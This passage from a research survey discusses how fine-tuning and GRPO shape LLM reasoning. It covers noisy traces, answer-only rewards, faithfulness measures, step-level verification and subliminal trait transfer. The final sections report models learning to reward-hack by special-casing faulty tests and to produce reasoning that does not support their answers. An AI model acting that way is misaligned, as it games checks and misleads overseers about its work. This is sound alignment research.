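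*VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports a failure with ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on an existing set of reasoning traces about videos, then applied GRPO.

| Training | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| RL only | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

After SFT and then GRPO, the model still performed worse than it had before either stage. The researchers blame low-quality traces, although a mismatch between the traces and the model's own style could have a similar effect. In either case, GRPO doesn't always recover the performance lost during SFT.

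### What students learn from wrong content

Earlier work on SFT without reinforcement learning also found that models can learn from traces that contain many errors. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces, on altered versions of those traces, and on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. They averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks.

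| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than its content. Misra and colleagues cite this study as evidence that corrupted content does the harm, which is the opposite of what it found. In their own experiments, SFT scores did fall sharply with wrong content, but they trained a small base model that still had to learn the task, while Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model that was already good at mathematics.

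The result offers limited reassurance about rationalized traces. A wrong digit leaves the argument's outline intact, but a rationalization often omits the derivation, which is closer to deleting steps, and deleting steps did much more damage. Structure and content are also hard to separate, because shuffling a trace may put a conclusion before the facts that support it.

Later work supports the basic finding. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on either the 22,222 correct solutions or the 25,778 wrong ones. Models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much. They did not simply memorize the errors, since one 4-billion-parameter model trained on wrong solutions went from 13.1%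 to 34.6% accuracy on the problems in its training set.

This comparison doesn't control for difficulty, though. Wrong solutions come disproportionately from hard problems, and practice on harder problems may offset some of the harm from the errors. Traces in a style familiar to the model being trained may also help. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written traces with wrong answers could be better training data than correct human-written ones, and attributed this partly to the model-written traces being closer to the student model's distribution.

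To test the filters on mathematics, *OpenThoughts* applied each one to 63,200 answers written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 of the remaining examples.

| Selection of answers | Average, all benchmarks | Average, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Answers verified by a GPT model | 40.0 | 61.4 |

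Verification did worse than random selection, perhaps because it removed more answers to hard questions. Some filters beat random selection for programming and science, but none clearly beat keeping everything, so the project skipped answer filtering. This result is compatible with the gain from PURE in HEAL's experiments, since PURE removed suspicious traces written with hints, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote these answers without hints. *OpenThoughts* did not test how the choice of filter affects later reinforcement learning.

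### Why a reward on answers can leave bad reasoning in place

A model's reasoning can get worse while its answers improve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares individual steps in a model's responses before and after distillation on medical reasoning. Both versions answered the same 784 questions correctly, so an answer check would have passed all of these responses. But the share of steps with an error rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps too uncertain to classify.

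GRPO rewards a sound derivation and a rationalization equally when they reach the same answer, so it favors sound reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning succeeds more often. During reinforcement learning, the prompt no longer contains the answer, so a model that has learned to rationalize must choose an answer itself before justifying it.

Suppose half of a model's attempts derive an answer, while the other half pick an answer immediately and then justify it. The table uses invented success rates to compare the average advantage GRPO would give each kind of attempt.

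| Problem | Derivation succeeds | Immediate answer succeeds | Advantage of derivation | Advantage of immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to guess | 90% | 10% | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Familiar | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar, with an error-prone derivation | 80% | 90% | −0.14 | +0.14 |

When the answer to a problem is hard to guess, GRPO strongly discourages traces that start with an answer and then justify it. It does not discourage them on familiar problems, where the model can get the answer without reasoning, and it even favours them if writing out the derivation introduces mistakes. Reinforcement learning should therefore improve reasoning mainly on problems the model needs reasoning to solve.

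### Whether the answer depends on the trace

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of traces before and after reinforcement learning and found a pattern much like this one.

**Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR)** measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after each token and force the model to answer. If the answer has probability p_k after the first k of T tokens and p_T after the whole trace, then

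$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\left(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.95, and almost zero for 0.94 and 0.95. If the probability stays at 0.2 for half of the trace and then jumps to 0.95, the CIR is about 0.17. If it jumps after the first tenth, the CIR is only 0.03, even if the model derived the answer in that tenth and spent the rest checking it. A low score therefore doesn't prove the reasoning was useless.

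**Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR)** measures whether someone could recover the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the answer from the trace, and GPT-4o-mini then predicts the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they differ.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, which includes problems such as rotating a matrix, counting bits and solving small Sudokus. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. In some cases the model learned to solve the task while its trace shrank to a vague plan.

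They also trained a version of the model to answer these tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, the model that reasoned was about 5 points less accurate than the one that answered directly, but on the remaining tasks it was 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that reward alone does not put useful reasoning into a trace when the model can answer without it.

A small cold start changed this. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini explain the solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned the model on the explanations without the final answers, then applied the same reinforcement learning. The scores at the end were roughly as follows:

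| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped at about 30% without the expert traces and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that SFT on full traces made a model's reasoning support its answers more often. Neither experiment compared sound traces with unsound ones of the same form, so the benefit may come from training on sound reasoning or just from learning to write out each step.

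Adding CIR or SR to the reward produced a similar improvement without expert traces. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and SR still improved.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. The rationalized garden trace from earlier picks sides of 4 and 9 without using the perimeter. It would still get a perfect SR, because a reader can multiply 4 by 9 even with the 36 deleted, with or without the question. Its CIR will also be high if the model's answer depends on having written those sides down.

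### Rewarding individual steps

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, reward the claims in the trace as well as the answer. Their method, verifiable process supervision (VPS), uses the cold start to teach a format that a program can read, then uses reinforcement learning to make the claims accurate. For chess, it works like this:

1. A program takes 10,000 positions analysed by the chess engine Stockfish and writes a trace for each in fixed wording. The trace covers three candidate moves, with claims about captures, checks, the likely continuation and the chance of winning.
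2. The researchers fine-tune the model on these traces.
3. During reinforcement learning, a program extracts the claims from each of the model's own traces and compares them with the rules of chess or the engine's analysis. Each kind of claim gets a score r_k from 0 to 1.
4. The model receives a combined reward for the format, the chosen move and the claims:

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k$$

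The weights w_k sum to 1 and shift during training towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong. Because the format is fixed, the method doesn't need a judge model to read the trace.

The table compares VPS with ordinary GRPO from the same kind of cold start. Win-rate error is the average gap between the model's stated chance of winning and the engine's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consistency is the share of positions in which the model chooses the move it rated highest.

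| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT, then GRPO | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT, then GRPO | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

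Ordinary GRPO more than doubled the accuracy of both models but made their reasoning much worse. The Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Its win-rate error was 0.732, while always guessing a 50% chance would have kept the error to 0.5 or less. The cold-start traces came from a strong engine, so reinforcement learning created these flaws.

Kim and colleagues found much the same on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

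| Training | Correct answers | Correct arithmetic in steps | Answer agrees with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| GRPO only | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

After SFT and GRPO, accuracy on GSM8K was 31 points higher than after SFT alone, but the arithmetic in the steps had hardly improved and more than a third of the answers disagreed with the trace. A model can therefore recover its accuracy on this benchmark without reasoning soundly, which bears directly on the result of Misra and colleagues, who also used GSM8K.

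VPS improves the reasoning without losing accuracy, but only where its checks can detect errors. Correct arithmetic can still be irrelevant. Of the six error types that Misra and colleagues inserted, only the miscalculation makes an equation false. The other five usually lead to a wrong answer, which the ordinary reward would catch. The garden rationalization would pass both checks, because its arithmetic and its final answer are correct. To reject it, a program would have to check that the sides follow from the perimeter. The chess checks are stronger because they compare each claim with an independent analysis, but few subjects have a tool like Stockfish to provide one.

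### Traits that pass a correctness filter

A student can also pick up habits from a teacher that aren't errors at all. Cloud and colleagues gave this the name "subliminal learning" in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with open models:

1. A teacher model gets a prompt telling it that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
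2. A program discards every response that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. A student model trains on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

No correctness filter would catch this, because the lists contain no errors. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could acquire misaligned behaviour in the same way from data that look safe. According to the theory it describes, the student picks up the trait if its starting parameters are close enough to the teacher's. Cold starts often meet that condition, at least roughly. For example, DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, and in STaR the model writes its own traces.

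The effect seems fragile, though. The open-model experiments used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that the trait passed on best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

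A cold start that trains all of a model's weights may therefore carry little of this risk. The evidence is incomplete, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The training method may matter too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) points out that SFT passes on only the tokens the teacher sampled, while distillation on the teacher's full probabilities gives the student more information through which hidden traits can pass.

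Habits written openly into the traces are probably a bigger concern. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), a model wrote programs for problems that each had one wrong test case. It could solve the problem as described or cheat by writing special code to pass the faulty test. The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, kept only the honest ones, and trained the model on them without that prompt. Even so, the model cheated more often after training.

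The likely cause is the reasoning in the traces. About half of them mentioned a test case, and 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests. These traces would be difficult to filter by reading, because most look innocent. In a random sample of ten, only two were as suspicious as the examples in the original post, and one was borderline. The judge model used to filter for honest solutions also missed two or three cheats, which the researchers later removed by hand.

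STaR's rationalization has the same structure: the model writes its reasoning with a hint, then trains on it without the hint. A model trained this way might learn to aim for an expected answer, as the programming model learned to aim for the tests, but this experiment didn't test answer hints. The mechanism can also help developers. Azarbal describes a later method that generates responses under a prompt discouraging misbehaviour, then trains the model to give them under a more permissive prompt.

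Reinforcement learning won't remove a habit of cheating if the tests used for the reward have the fault that the cheating exploits. A program with special code for the faulty test passes and earns the full reward, while a correct solution fails, so GRPO makes the cheating more likely.
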